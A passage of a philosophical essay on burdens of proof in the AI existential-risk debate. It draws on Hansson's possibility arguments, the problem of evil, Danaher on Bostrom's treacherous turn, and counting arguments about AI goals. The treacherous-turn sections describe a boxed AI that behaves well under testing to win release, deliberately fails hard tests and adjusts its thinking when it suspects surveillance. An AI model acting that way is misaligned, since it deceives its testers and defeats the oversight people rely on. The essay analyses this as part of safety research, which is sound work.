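The main trouble with possibility arguments is that people can invent an unlimited number of them. Almost any action or failure to act could start a social conflict that ends in war. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), Hansson adds that any new medical treatment could have unexpected lethal side effects, and that terrorists could find a use for any new device. Nobody can act on all these possibilities. He warns against considering only the ones that somebody happens to have mentioned, or picking those that favour what one already believes.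 He thinks a biased selection is most likely when only one side of a dispute has rich or passionate advocates.

### Alternative effects and alternative causes

Hansson proposes two tests. The test of alternative effects looks for another possible result of A, which he calls B′, that points the other way. B′ defeats the negative argument if two premises are true:

- If A happens, B′ is no less plausible than B.
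- It is at least as urgent to bring about B′ as to prevent B.

For example, nanotechnology might lead to brain implants that control people's behaviour (B), but it might also lead to implants that let disabled people move and feel again (B′). B′ counts as "no less plausible" if nobody can tell which of the two is more plausible, so the objector doesn't have to estimate any probabilities. But if there is evidence that B is more likely, the objector can't ignore it and keep arguing from possibilities.

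The test of alternative causes asks whether giving up A would make any difference. Here the premises are:

- Without A, B′ is no less plausible than B is with A.
- It is at least as urgent to prevent B′ as to prevent B.

When B′ is the same outcome as B, the second premise is trivial. For example, some critics said that nanotechnology could widen the gap between people who have it and people who don't. Hansson answers that this is true of any useful new technology, including whatever governments would fund instead of nanotechnology. The test also applies to hopes. Supporters said that nanotechnology could provide cheap desalination, but nobody knew whether nanotechnology, biotechnology or something else would do so. Hansson thinks that without a credible outline of how nanotechnology would do it, this hope supports research in general, not nanotechnology in particular.

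Hansson's formal versions of these objections each end with the reverse of the original conclusion, so defeating an argument against A turns it into an argument for A. He corrects this in a note. If bringing about B′ is exactly as urgent as preventing B, the objection cancels the argument against A but gives no reason to do A. A developer who matches every possible catastrophe with an equally important possible benefit has therefore answered the critic but has not met a decision burden. If B′ matters more than B, there is a positive argument for A, but it must pass the same tests.

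### Searching for possibilities on both sides

In 2011 Hansson made the two tests the third step of a five-step procedure. The first step is to search for possibilities that point in different directions, and the second is to evaluate them scientifically. The fourth is to judge how serious the remaining possibilities are, and the fifth is to look back on the decision from an imagined future. We can apply these steps to the argument that nobody should build advanced AI because it could have goals that lead it to destroy humanity.

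Possibilities on the other side are easy to find. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course at Stanford on the social and economic impact of AI, gives several in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, July 2026). AI might help people survive an asteroid strike, runaway climate change or the collapse of global supply chains. Other dangers don't depend on an AI system's own goals. A reader commenting on Kaplan's article worries about states using AI for surveillance, targeting and detention, with responsibility spread so thinly that nobody is accountable. Not building AI could also have bad effects, such as deaths from a disease that AI would have helped to cure.

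### What physics could do in 1942

Scientific evaluation can refute a possibility or make it specific enough to assess. *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a September 2026 article in Homeland Security Newswire, recounts an example. In 1942, scientists working on what became the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, asked whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy, which might heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reactions could not release energy faster than the atmosphere would dissipate it, and the first bomb test went ahead in 1945.

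The article calls for the same discipline in the debate about AI. The severity of an outcome is little guide to its probability, so analysts should separately examine likelihood, consequences and what systems can demonstrably do. Its example is a warning by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet through a network of hijacked computers. The article accepts that such possibilities deserve serious investigation, but argues that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence".

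The events of 1942 illustrate that slogan poorly. In this account, the people building the bomb investigated whether the air would burn without first requiring extraordinary evidence that it would, and they went ahead once they had evidence that the test was safe. They met a decision burden, whereas the slogan puts a debater's burden on whoever gives the warning. Both burdens can be reasonable, but the second doesn't follow from the story. It is also unclear which claims about AI are extraordinary. Someone who thinks good goals are very hard to instil will find a developer's assurance of safety at least as extraordinary as a prediction of disaster.

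A harder problem is that AI developers may have nothing comparable to calculate. Air as hot as an atomic fireball was unprecedented, as superintelligence would be, but the physicists had laws they trusted at those temperatures, and they could reduce the danger to one question, whether energy would build up faster than it escaped. No accepted law connects how developers train a system to the final goals it ends up with. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also from September 2026, points out another difference. A nuclear weapon does its harm directly, but much of the harm from AI would come later, when people misuse models that companies have released. A calculation made before release would have to cover what those people might do.

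People disagree about what could replace a calculation. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, extrapolates from GPT-3 to GPT-6 to GPT-9, each more intelligent than the last, and concludes that AI will at some point be more intelligent than people. This is evidence about what future systems could do, but not about which goals they would have. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends examining the pathways to catastrophe and the mathematics behind figures that look precise. This is fair, and assurances of safety that look precise should be examined in the same way.

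Scientists can also dismiss a possibility without a calculation like Bethe's. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a huge particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth. As Hansson notes, particles from space with as much energy or more hit the planet all the time without destroying it. There is no such record of harmless superintelligences. Researchers tested the claim that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism, and found that autism was no more common among vaccinated people. Nobody has described a plausible way for the vaccine to cause it, either. There are no superhuman AI systems to compare, but people have described how harmful goals could arise in them. Training may reward something other than what the designers wanted. Kaplan denies that this would give a system goals of its own, arguing that computers have no goals apart from what people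 tell them to do. The two sides therefore disagree about the mechanism, and experiments on existing systems can provide some evidence about it.

The way biologists handled early genetic modification may be a better model for AI than the bomb. In July 1974, soon after the first successful experiments in modifying DNA, researchers voluntarily put off some of the work because of its potential dangers. After months of study, participants at a conference in February 1975 agreed that the dangers were manageable, and the experiments resumed with safeguards. Hansson thinks massive evidence has since shown that they were right. He complains that activists still describe genetic modification as a new technology with largely unknown effects. He thinks scientific evaluation should be able to end a possibility argument, even if it can't prove that nothing will go wrong.

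Even when experts can calculate a risk, they may get it wrong. Hansson (2016), in *Evaluating the Uncertainties*, describes an influential 1975 report on nuclear power that predicted one accident damaging the reactor core per 20,000 years of reactor operation. After about 15,000 years of operation there had been ten, about thirteen times the predicted rate. So even if someone calculated the risk from dangerous AI goals, officials would have to allow for the chance that the calculation was wrong.

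### Replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity"

Kaplan applies the test of alternative effects to the argument for catastrophe, whose core he thinks is "easy to neuter". He tells readers to substitute "save humanity" for "destroy humanity" and notice how much more plausible the result seems. For example, people could use AI to design deadly viruses, but they could use the same AI to develop vaccines quickly, perhaps even one that worked against all such viruses. He asks whether fear of the viruses should make us give up the vaccines.

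The first premise requires that AI saving humanity be at least as plausible as AI destroying it. Kaplan's list of threats shows that AI could help with them, but saving humanity from extinction takes more than helping. AI can save humanity only if humanity would otherwise die out, so the probability of a rescue can't be higher than the probability of extinction without AI. Suppose the probability of extinction without AI is one in a thousand over the next century. Then AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it only if the chance that it destroys humanity is below that, and Kaplan's opponents think the chance is much higher. If "save humanity" only means saving a very large number of lives, it is far more plausible, but less important than avoiding extinction.

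One can also dispute the second premise, that bringing about the benefit is at least as urgent as preventing the harm. If developers hold back a benign system, people can still have its benefits later, but nobody can undo human extinction if developers build a system that causes it. This makes preventing extinction more urgent than having a universal vaccine ten years sooner, even though people would die during the delay.

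This reply fails if humanity dies out during the delay from something only AI could have stopped, such as a pandemic, because that loss is also permanent. It also fails if the delay never ends, since the benefits of AI would then be lost for good. The reply is weaker if nobody learns how to make AI safer during the delay, which would then only postpone the danger.

The test of alternative causes also applies to Kaplan's hopes. Engineers might deflect an asteroid without advanced AI, and some other technology might provide cheap desalination. His more concrete example is self-driving vehicles, which he says could reduce the toll of road accidents, which kill more than a million people a year, by 80 to 90 percent. But he also says we already have this technology, so while it is a good reason not to ban all AI, it is a much weaker reason to build superintelligence.

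He uses the same test against his opponents when he says that the risk of engineered viruses "is just as real without" AI. The test requires the disaster to be at least as plausible without AI as with it, so it isn't enough that someone could make such a virus without AI. Equal plausibility is hard to believe if AI speeds up biology as much as Kaplan hopes.

The result also depends on whose action A is. If A is the world's development of advanced AI, no AI system can destroy humanity without A. Other causes still could, but most would exist with or without AI. If A is one company's decision to train one system, and its competitors are about to train similar ones, extinction may be nearly as plausible without A. The possibility argument then gives that company a much weaker reason to stop on its own, but it is no weaker as an argument for a rule that binds all of them. The company would still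 have to show that its competitors would go ahead and that its own system wouldn't add to the danger.

### How serious the possibility is

Hansson judges the possibilities that remain by how novel they are, whether their effects have any limit in space or time, and whether they interfere with complex systems that are in balance. Extinction caused by AI clearly has no such limit. Most people would also call it novel. But Kaplan sees programs that write programs as the end point of decades of progress in programming languages, and Breakthrough Journal argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. The third criterion is less clear in its application. An AI system that seized control of power grids or financial markets would interfere with complex systems, but one that answered questions for a few researchers might not.

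A possibility can meet these criteria without being realistic. In 1969, some people feared that "polywater", a supposed form of water, would convert ordinary water into more of itself until it had destroyed all life on Earth. It would have met all three criteria, and some people proposed precautions against it. But its alleged properties made little sense chemically, and scientists soon showed that it did not exist. Hansson therefore puts scientific evaluation before the question of seriousness. The AI argument reaches that question because nobody has refuted it in this way, though a refutation could still rule it out.

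### Looking back on the decision

The last step of the procedure is hypothetical retrospection, which Hansson explains in detail in *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007). The decision-maker imagines different possible futures and asks whether the decision would look morally acceptable in hindsight in each of them. She judges it by her present values and by what people knew at the time of the decision. A factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building can defend the decision even if there is never a fire, because there might have been one. If there is a fire, he may regret not buying a much more expensive sprinkler system, but he can still defend that choice if a fire had seemed unlikely and the money had better uses.

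Hansson's rule compares options by the future in which each would be hardest to defend. If an option is acceptable in every future, the decision-maker should choose it. Otherwise, they should choose the option that violates moral requirements least when seen from its hardest future. This differs from avoiding the worst outcome, because the judgment of each option takes account of how probable each future seemed at the time of the decision. If nobody would be left to look back, as after extinction, Hansson allows an imaginary judge with the decision-maker's moral standards.

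Here is how the rule might work for AI, with invented scores from 0 (fully acceptable) to 10.

| Option | Future in which it is hardest to defend | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Release a powerful system without testing its goals | The system has harmful goals and destroys humanity | 9 |
| Release it only if it passes careful tests | The system passes, then destroys humanity | 4 |
| Never build it | A pandemic kills billions whom it could have saved | 7 |

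The rule favours testing, because careful developers could say that they had good reason to think the system was safe. But if people already knew that a system with harmful goals could easily pass the tests, the developers would have no such reason, and the score for testing might rise to 8. The rule would then favour never building the system. The result therefore depends heavily on what the tests can detect, which the procedure can't determine. Hansson also admits that when the stakes are high, there may be no option acceptable in every future.

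Looking back in this way also draws attention to who put whom at risk. Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, although good enough reasons can override that right. Drivers endanger pedestrians and each other, but he thinks this is acceptable when everyone exposed to the risk benefits from the system that permits it. If AI could cause extinction, it endangers people who never use it and own no shares in the companies that build it. On Hansson's account, a developer who wants to impose that risk should be able to explain how those people benefit.

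### Reasoning about possibilities without probabilities

Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, is less impressed by the symmetry tests. He calls such arguments weak and preliminary, because each considers only some of an option's possible effects, and a fuller analysis will make them obsolete. He suggests treating them as steps towards more complex arguments. This fits the exchange with Kaplan, which soon moved from the bare substitution to how likely extinction is without AI and how long a delay would last.

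Analysts can't always make up for missing evidence by inventing probabilities. Betz reports that most statisticians who treat probabilities as degrees of belief accept that no starting probabilities are free of subjective judgement, which would include giving every outcome the same probability when there is no evidence. He prefers to sort possibilities by what people know about them. People "verify" a possibility by showing that it is consistent with their background knowledge, and "falsify" it by showing that, given this knowledge, it will not happen, as Bethe and his colleagues did for the ignition of the atmosphere.

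The possibility that AI destroys humanity is harder to classify. Bostrom and Armstrong's descriptions of a highly intelligent agent with harmful goals contain no contradiction, but verifying a possibility in Betz's sense requires more. The whole story, including how developers train the system and how it becomes powerful enough to defeat everyone else, would have to be consistent with everything people know about computing, biology and politics. Many researchers think it is. Kaplan thinks it isn't, but his claim that computers have no goals of their own is itself disputed, so he hasn't falsified the possibility either.

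There are decision rules that need no probabilities. One that Betz describes, the Hurwicz criterion, considers only the best and worst cases. It multiplies the value of the best case by a number β between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of the worst case by 1 − β, and adds the results. Suppose that the best case for building advanced AI is worth 100, the worst case is extinction at −1,000, and not building it is worth 0. Building it scores

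100β − 1,000(1 − β),

which is above 0 only if β is greater than about 0.91. β isn't an estimate of how likely the best case is. It expresses how much weight the decision-maker gives to the best case compared with the worst, so two officials who agree about all the evidence can still reach opposite decisions.

The answer also depends on which outcomes count as possible. If Kaplan persuades an official to strike extinction off the list, the worst case might be a series of serious accidents, valued at −50. Building AI then scores above 0 whenever β is greater than one third. Betz cites Hansson's point that where we draw the line between possible and impossible outcomes can influence a decision as much as the choice of rule.

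## Why consistency proves less without a benevolent designer

Philosophers of religion have long argued about whether a perfectly good, all-powerful God could exist in a world that contains evil. Many believers answer that God could have a good reason for allowing evil. A developer who says that a powerful AI system could turn out to have good goals argues similarly, since both describe a way for things to be all right. But the believer also assumes that the designer is benevolent, which no developer can assume.

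### The logical problem of evil

The philosopher J. L. Mackie (1955), in *Evil and Omnipotence*, argued that most believers accept three statements that cannot all be true:

- God is omnipotent (all-powerful).
- God is wholly good.
- Evil exists.

These claims don't contradict each other on their own, so Mackie adds two rules: a good thing always eliminates evil as far as it can, and there are no limits to what an omnipotent thing can do. A good and omnipotent being would therefore eliminate evil completely. *God and Purported Logical Arguments from Evil and Suffering* (2024) classes such arguments as the strongest arguments from evil, because their conclusion is that God and the evil in the world are logically incompatible.

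Anyone can escape the problem by giving up one of the statements, for example by accepting that God is not quite omnipotent. Mackie complains that believers often give one up without admitting it. Some say that evil is a necessary means to good. A dentist can say this about the pain of an extraction, because she has no other way to remove the tooth. God would be in the dentist's position only if causal laws limited his power.

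Mackie thinks the most important proposed solution to the problem of evil is that people cause evil by their own free choices, and that a world of free people is better than one of innocent automata. He objects that if someone can freely choose well on one occasion, it must be logically possible to do so on every occasion, so an omnipotent God could have made people who always freely choose well.

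### How a single story can show consistency

Alvin Plantinga (1974), in *God, Freedom, and Evil*, replied that Mackie had not found a contradiction. To derive one, a critic has to add rules that are necessarily true, and Mackie's rule about good things isn't. A good being might leave an evil alone if removing it would also remove a greater good. For instance, no one can bear pain magnificently without being in pain, and not even an omnipotent being could change that. A critic who alleges a contradiction carries a debater's burden, and Plantinga thinks no critic has met it.

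Plantinga says believers can't presume that their beliefs are consistent until someone proves otherwise. The charge that a set of beliefs is contradictory, in the logical sense at issue here, is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so if it is even possibly true, it is true. The same presumption would require us to treat the charge as possible, because nobody has refuted it. The beliefs would then be both consistent and contradictory. Lycan's rule that whoever calls something impossible owes an argument seems to have the same problem if people use it to justify believing in possibilities without evidence.

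Plantinga therefore tries to prove consistency by describing a possible situation in which all the statements would be true. He illustrates this with a crude behaviourist who believes that thinking is nothing but movements of the larynx, and who says that Jones cannot have thought in May if his larynx did not move after 30 April. But suppose Jones had an operation on 30 April that kept his larynx still, and he spent May writing a splendid paper on Kant. Because this story is possible, the statements that his larynx did not move after 30 April and that he thought in May are consistent, even if Jones does not exist.

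Plantinga's story about God is the free will defence. He calls an action free if nothing beforehand causes the person to do it or not to do it. A world with free people who do more good than evil is more valuable than a world without free people, other things being equal. God can create free people but cannot cause them to do only what is right, because then they would not be acting freely. So it is possible that God could not have created a world with moral good but no moral evil. Plantinga can agree with Mackie that a world in which everyone always freely does right is possible, but whether it comes about depends partly on what the people in it choose.

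Some philosophers think a person can act freely even when earlier events determine every choice, as long as she would have acted differently had she chosen differently. If they are right, God could have determined everyone to choose well while leaving them free. Plantinga finds this account of freedom utterly implausible. He says one might as well claim that jail doesn't limit a prisoner's freedom because he would be free if he were not in jail.

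### Defences, explanations and probabilities

For Plantinga, a theodicy explains why God actually allows evil, while a defence gives only a reason God might have. In *Plantinga on the Problem of Evil* (1985), Adams quotes Plantinga as saying that the reason "need not be so much as plausible". The story in a defence can even be false, but the people who hear it must accept that it is possible. *Transworld Sanctity and Plantinga's Free Will Defense* proposes that a defence succeeds only if it would be unreasonable to withhold belief from three claims: that the story gives God a reason to permit evil, that it is compatible with God's existence, and that the story and God's existence together entail that there is evil.

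Suppose a shop's till is £500 short, and the cashier says a colleague might have taken the money. This shows that the till could be short even if the cashier is honest. But the manager still doesn't know where the money went, and he may still think the cashier probably took it.

The philosopher William Rowe's argument that God probably does not exist resembles the manager's suspicion of the cashier. The legal scholar John Danaher summarises it in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). A deer suffers in a forest fire with nobody around to see it. Its suffering does not seem necessary for any greater good, so it probably isn't. Philosophers call an evil gratuitous if no outweighing good logically requires it. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would not allow gratuitous evil, so the deer's suffering is evidence that God does not exist.

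Rowe could accept all of Plantinga's defence without giving up this argument. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) asks whose freedom could explain deer that burned alive millions of years ago. He reports that C. S. Lewis and the theologian David Bentley Hart point to demons, who were also free and also fell. That answer is enough for a defence, which only has to be possible, but it doesn't rebut Rowe without some reason to think that demons are responsible for forest fires.

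The same distinctions apply to AI. If a critic says that a system more intelligent than people could not possibly care about them, the developer can answer with one coherent story about a system that does. That story doesn't answer a critic who says only that harm is likely.

When a system does something alarming in a test, its developer can nearly always think of a harmless explanation, such as that the system misread the instructions. This shows only that the behaviour is compatible with good goals, just as a short till is compatible with an honest cashier, so the developer still has to find out what happened.

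### Four kinds of designer

Showing that evil is consistent with God's existence matters a great deal to a believer. If she has other grounds for believing in a perfectly good, all-powerful and all-knowing God, she can infer that God has a good reason for every evil, including those nobody can explain. Plantinga asks why anyone would expect a believer to be the first to know the reason. The believer's confidence comes from her beliefs about the designer, and the defence only removes an objection to them.

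An AI developer cannot appeal to a benevolent designer. Mackie remarks in passing that it makes perfectly good sense to say that a human mechanic has made a machine he cannot control. The mechanic's choice of materials and structure determines what the machine will do, but he does not know everything about either, so he may not foresee what the machine will do. This describes AI developers even better, because they do not write a system's goals in directly.

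Developers are not omnipotent, so a developer with good intentions can still build a system with harmful goals. Good intentions therefore don't prove that the system's goals are harmless. What we can reasonably presume about a system depends on what kind of designer made it.

| Designer | What one may presume about the result | What still needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly good and all-powerful | It is good, or there is a good reason for whatever seems bad | That such a designer exists |
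| Good but fallible | Someone was trying to make it good | How often such attempts succeed |
| Indifferent process | Nothing either way | What the process tends to produce |
| Careless or hostile | If careless, nothing in its favour; if hostile, that someone was trying to make it harmful | How skilled the designer is, and whether anyone else checked the result |

Natural selection, the usual example of an indifferent process, produced human affection as well as the wasps that troubled Darwin, whose larvae eat caterpillars alive from the inside. A designer's skill is reassuring only if the designer is good, because a hostile designer might do less harm if it were incompetent.

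AI developers seem to belong in the second row, but the training program they use belongs in the third. A team may sincerely want a system that cares about its users, but the system's score is the program's only information about what the team wants.

Here is an invented example. An official thinks it 95 percent likely that a developer is trying to give a system benign goals. If so, she thinks the attempt has an 80 percent chance of success. If the developer is not trying, because it is careless or wants something else, she thinks there is still a 30 percent chance that the goals will be benign. Her overall probability of benign goals is

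0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.775, or 77.5 percent.

The developer could try to reassure her with its charter, its record of donations and the sincerity of its staff. But even if she became certain of its intentions, her estimate would rise only to 80 percent, the chance she gives a well-intentioned developer of succeeding. If it convinced her that such attempts succeed 95 percent of the time, her estimate would rise to about 92 percent, even if she kept her doubts about its intentions. If she learned that they do no better than luck, her estimate would fall to 30 percent, whatever the developer intended. She therefore mostly needs evidence about whether developers can get the goals they aim for. A consistent story about a benign system shows only that their chance of success need not be zero.

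A believer in a perfect God is 100 percent confident that God intended a good result and achieved it. She is already certain that the result is good, so she doesn't need to inspect it for evidence.

### Danaher on the treacherous turn

One proposed way to test a system's goals is to keep it in a "box", a controlled environment with realistic simulated situations, and release it only after it has behaved well in many trials. Bostrom objected in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a capable system with harmful goals might realise that behaving well would get it released. It would then behave well until it was too strong for anyone to stop. He called the eventual change in its behaviour the treacherous turn.

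Danaher noticed that Bostrom's objection resembles sceptical theism, a reply to Rowe. Sceptical theists accept that the deer's suffering seems pointless, but deny that we can infer that it probably is. They argue that humans know only a little about morality and the structure of reality, so the goods we can think of may not be representative of all the goods there are. God would know about the others. Similarly, Bostrom accepts that a boxed system may seem benign, but denies that testers can infer that it is, because the system may be following a longer-term plan than they can understand. In both cases, people with limited minds are trying to judge a far greater intelligence by what they can see of it.

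Danaher thinks Bostrom meant something close to ruling out such inferences altogether, though Bostrom may have meant only to warn testers to be careful. Bostrom raises the treacherous turn against several proposals for controlling AI, and he doubts that designers will recognise the problem in time. He also warns against interpreting the idea too narrowly. A system might deliberately fail hard tests to hide its abilities, or even let its programmers shut it down because it predicts that they will build a successor with similar goals. Bostrom also thinks that extinction risks deserve attention even when their probability is fairly low, which Danaher illustrates with figures of 0.05 and 0.1.

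Sceptical theism has awkward consequences, and Danaher asks whether the treacherous turn has them too. Suppose you find a small child in the woods, tied to a tree and bleeding to death. You should obviously help, but it is hard to see how a sceptical theist can be confident of this if, for all they know, the child's suffering is necessary for some greater good. Critics call this moral paralysis. Others argue that sceptical theists can't know whether God is lying to them. Sceptical theists have replies, and Danaher does not say who is right.

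For AI, the corresponding result would be paralysing suspicion. If a system can hide its intelligence, a dangerous one may already exist. Danaher's examples in 2015 were Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson, a program that had won a television quiz. On this reasoning, either could have been hiding its intelligence until a better time to act. He draws two opposite conclusions from this and does not say which is correct.

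One possible conclusion is that the treacherous turn is absurd and that Bostrom should abandon or revise it. Engineers constantly and successfully use a system's past behavior to predict its future behavior. Danaher compares the treacherous turn with David Hume's point that no number of past sunrises proves that the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume was right in a sense, but everyone rightly ignores his point when making plans. Danaher suspects that the AI debate has an absurdly low "modal standard", his term for the standard applied to claims about what a superintelligence could or would do, so that an outlandish scenario gains great practical importance merely because nobody can rule it out. If this conclusion is correct, AI may still be dangerous, but developers can be more confident in cautious testing.

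The opposite conclusion is that Bostrom does not go far enough. The scenarios seem outlandish because we are used to what beings like us can do, and we have little idea what a superintelligence would consider. In that case, Danaher says, we should shut down all existing AI research and hope that no system has made the turn already. Pointing to the benefits of AI would not help, because nobody could be sure that a system that cures diseases today would be good for humanity in the long run.

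Danaher thinks one difference between God and AI strengthens the case for being suspicious of AI. God is supposed to have created and to sustain everything, or nearly everything, so whatever we observe is some evidence of his intentions. It is strange to dismiss all of it, as sceptical theists seem to. A superintelligent AI would not have created the world, so most of what we observe would not be evidence of its goals, and testers would have only its behaviour in an artificial box to go on.

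The comparison leaves out some advantages that testers have over theologians. Testers can run copies of the same system through thousands of situations and look at the numbers inside it. Bostrom answers that a sufficiently intelligent system would suspect surveillance and adjust its thinking. But if the ability to deceive develops gradually, testers may catch some clumsy attempts before a system becomes that intelligent.

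### How much a passed test proves

Danaher's two conclusions both depend on the treacherous turn making tests worthless, and the official's figures show when it would. Before any test, she puts the probability of benign goals at 77.5 percent. Suppose a benign system always passes, and let *q* be the chance that a harmful one passes too. After the system passes, the probability that its goals are benign is

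0.775 ÷ (0.775 + 0.225 × *q*).

If harmful systems always pass, *q* is 1 and her estimate stays at 77.5 percent. If half of them pass, it rises to about 87 percent, and if only a tenth pass, to about 97 percent.

The possibility of a treacherous turn shows only that *q* may be above zero, not that it is 1. Someone who says that tests are worthless is making a strong claim about harmful systems and owes a reason for it, such as an account of how a system would come to recognise tests and fool the testers every time. A developer who relies on the tests owes a reason to think that *q* is low. Danaher asked what the modal standard should be, and mere possibility is too weak a standard for either side here.

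The comparison with Hume also seems unfair to Bostrom. A system with harmful goals would have a reason to behave well while people were watching it, whereas the sun has no motives at all. This is a specific reason to doubt good behavior under observation as evidence of safety, and it doesn't require doubting induction in general.

When *q* is 1, a passed test doesn't change the official's estimate that the system is benign, so the call to shut everything down goes too far. If she had good evidence from elsewhere that the system was 99.9 percent likely to be benign, her estimate would still be 99.9 percent after the test. How cautious she should be depends on that other evidence and on what is at stake. But a developer whose whole case is that the system has always behaved well can't use these tests to raise her starting estimate.

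### Whether moral insight comes with intelligence

There may be a reason to expect an AI to have good goals even if its designer is imperfect. Danaher says in a note that he has some sympathy for the view that intelligence and benevolence go together. He thinks a more intelligent being is more likely to discover and act on objective moral truths, if they exist and we can verify them. He mentions the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who has argued that God's omniscience may imply his perfect goodness.

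The argument is weaker for AI because a superintelligence would not be omniscient. It could know far more than any human and still lack whatever would have made it good. But even a tendency for greater knowledge to make an AI good would matter, because it would raise both the 80 percent and the 30 percent in the official's calculation. If both rose to 95 percent, the overall probability would be 95 percent whatever the developer had intended, and the official would no longer need to worry about the developer's skill.

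Carlsmith thinks this hope needs a particular kind of moral realism. On one version, moral truths have no effect on the natural world, so nobody would have any reason to think their values matched those truths, and people would be in no better position than an AI that wants paperclips. On another version, reason somehow gives minds access to moral truth, so intelligent aliens and AIs should come to agree with us about morality, much as we expect them to agree with us about mathematics. An AI that began by valuing paperclips would then change its mind after doing some moral philosophy, and developers would not need to train it to be good.

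Carlsmith notes that few realists think learning the moral truth would be enough to make an AI care about it. Most would say, like Dung, that an AI might learn the moral truth and not care. Carlsmith compares such an AI to the demons, who knew about God and rebelled. Realists who accept this possibility lose most of the reassurance, because they too must explain how the system would come to care. Those who still hold that learning the moral truth would be enough are predicting how minds develop, and they carry a debater's burden for that prediction like anyone else.

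### Trust without a guarantee

Yudkowsky thinks that many people who don't believe in God still reason as if someone were protecting them. His essay *Beyond the Reach of God* (4 October 2008) compares a world where God steps in when things become bad enough with one where everything happens because of physical laws. He illustrates the second with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. The starting position and the rules mathematically determine every later pattern, and nothing in the rules prevents a horrible one. If a pattern included conscious beings, innocent ones would suffer whenever the rules led to it.

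Yudkowsky thinks our world has no benevolent designer. He finds no one and nothing that would prevent human extinction, or an invention whose harm outweighs all the good technology has done. Some people may believe these things couldn't happen, and he admits that he once believed humanity couldn't become extinct. He concludes that people who can't imagine such outcomes aren't ready to discuss their probability.

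The thought experiment, like the proof that Ana and Ben read, affects only people who were relying on a guarantee. Someone who trusts technology because of its track record can accept everything Yudkowsky says about the Game of Life and still expect AI to go well, although that record doesn't include anything more intelligent than people.

Carlsmith calls Yudkowsky's attitude "deep atheism" because it extends the distrust that other atheists reserve for God to nature, human institutions and intelligence itself. If a perfect God were the source of everything, we could expect whatever exists to be good in some way before looking at it. Without God, a thing's existence is no reason to expect it to be good. Carlsmith compares this with a murder that any of a million people might have committed. A detective who starts by asking whether Mortimer Snodgrass did it has skipped finding evidence that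 points to him in particular. Similarly, "this thing is good" describes only one of the many ways the thing could be, so the claim usually needs evidence.

This doesn't justify presuming that things are bad, because being bad is also a particular way to be. Carlsmith's starting point is indifference, as in the third row of the table. He adds that indifference can be dangerous, because a system that is indifferent to people may have a use for the matter they are made of. He also concedes that the starting point depends on one's values. Shaking a box of sand probably won't make a sandcastle, which will disappoint someone who wants one but satisfy someone who only wants there not to be one. Similarly, someone who thinks a good world is one without suffering can start out more optimistic than Yudkowsky, who thinks a good future must have many specific features. Temperament may also affect where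 people start. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) observes in *Notes on deep atheism* that personal tragedies and encounters with nature's brutality can change someone's stance towards the universe, often through emotion and instinct more than scientific belief.

Carlsmith thinks that deep atheists can still trust parents, teachers and institutions when they have evidence that these are reliable, and that such evidence is often easy to find. He cites Kaj Sotala's point that vigilance uses up resources, and that the bare possibility of danger does not justify using them. A child who checks everything her parents tell her will waste a lot of time if they are nearly always right and she is no better at finding mistakes.

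Evidence can also quickly overturn a starting presumption. Carlsmith says that most arrangements of atoms are not cars, yet he can show you his car. Cars are common because people know how to make them, and anyone who has watched a factory make a thousand working cars will expect the next one to work too. An AI developer would deserve the same confidence if it could show that it produces the goals it wants in its AIs as reliably as a car factory produces cars.

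## Default assumptions about which goals are likely

Many people who worry about AI start by assuming that most possible goals would be bad for humans. They conclude that anyone who expects a system to end up with a good goal must explain why it would, which is known as the counting argument. The orthogonality thesis shows only that harmful goals are possible, and the counting argument is one attempt to show that they are likely.

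A forum post called *counting arguments in ai safety* sets out the general form:

- Among the things we might get, there are far more Xs than Ys.
- So unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X.

Only a tiny fraction of the goals an AI could have are supposedly compatible with our survival. The argument therefore puts the burden of proof in the debate on optimists, who have to give a strong reason to expect an AI to have one of those goals.

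### A map of an unknown planet

In one online discussion, a commenter compares an AI's goals to the surface of the most distant Earth-sized planet in the Milky Way. Nobody has seen that planet, but we can be very confident that its surface does not match a map of the Earth, because there are so many other ways it could look. The commenter admits that planets' surfaces are not random draws, and that the one Earth-sized planet we have examined closely matches the map, but thinks these facts hardly matter when the map is such a small part of what is possible. The commenter thinks the same is true of AI, so the burden of proof should fall on whoever claims that AI will be fine by default.

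The commenter was still glad that researchers were moving away from arguments about the burden of proof. If geologists learned how continents drift, they could estimate how likely each kind of map is instead of relying on a count. The commenter expected such knowledge to confirm what the count already suggested.

Another participant strongly disagreed, replying that people understand the space of possible goals far too poorly to say that everything outside a very small region leads to disaster. The participant argued that anyone who says so is reasoning in a circle, by assuming that goals are by default unlimited in scale and concerned only with consequences, and then concluding that limited goals are hard to get. The commenter did not think the reasoning was circular but admitted there was a good chance of being wrong.

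The comparison works because a map of the Earth is very specific. We would be much less confident that the distant planet has no mountains, since many possible surfaces include them. So it matters whether a harmless AI is more like a planet that matches the map exactly or one that has mountains. If the AI has to share every detail of human morality, it is like the planet that matches the map. But a system whose only goal was to prove theorems on the computers it already had, and then stop, would be harmless without sharing our morality.

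### Counting goals in two ways

The counting argument relies on the principle of indifference, under which we treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour one over another. But the resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities.

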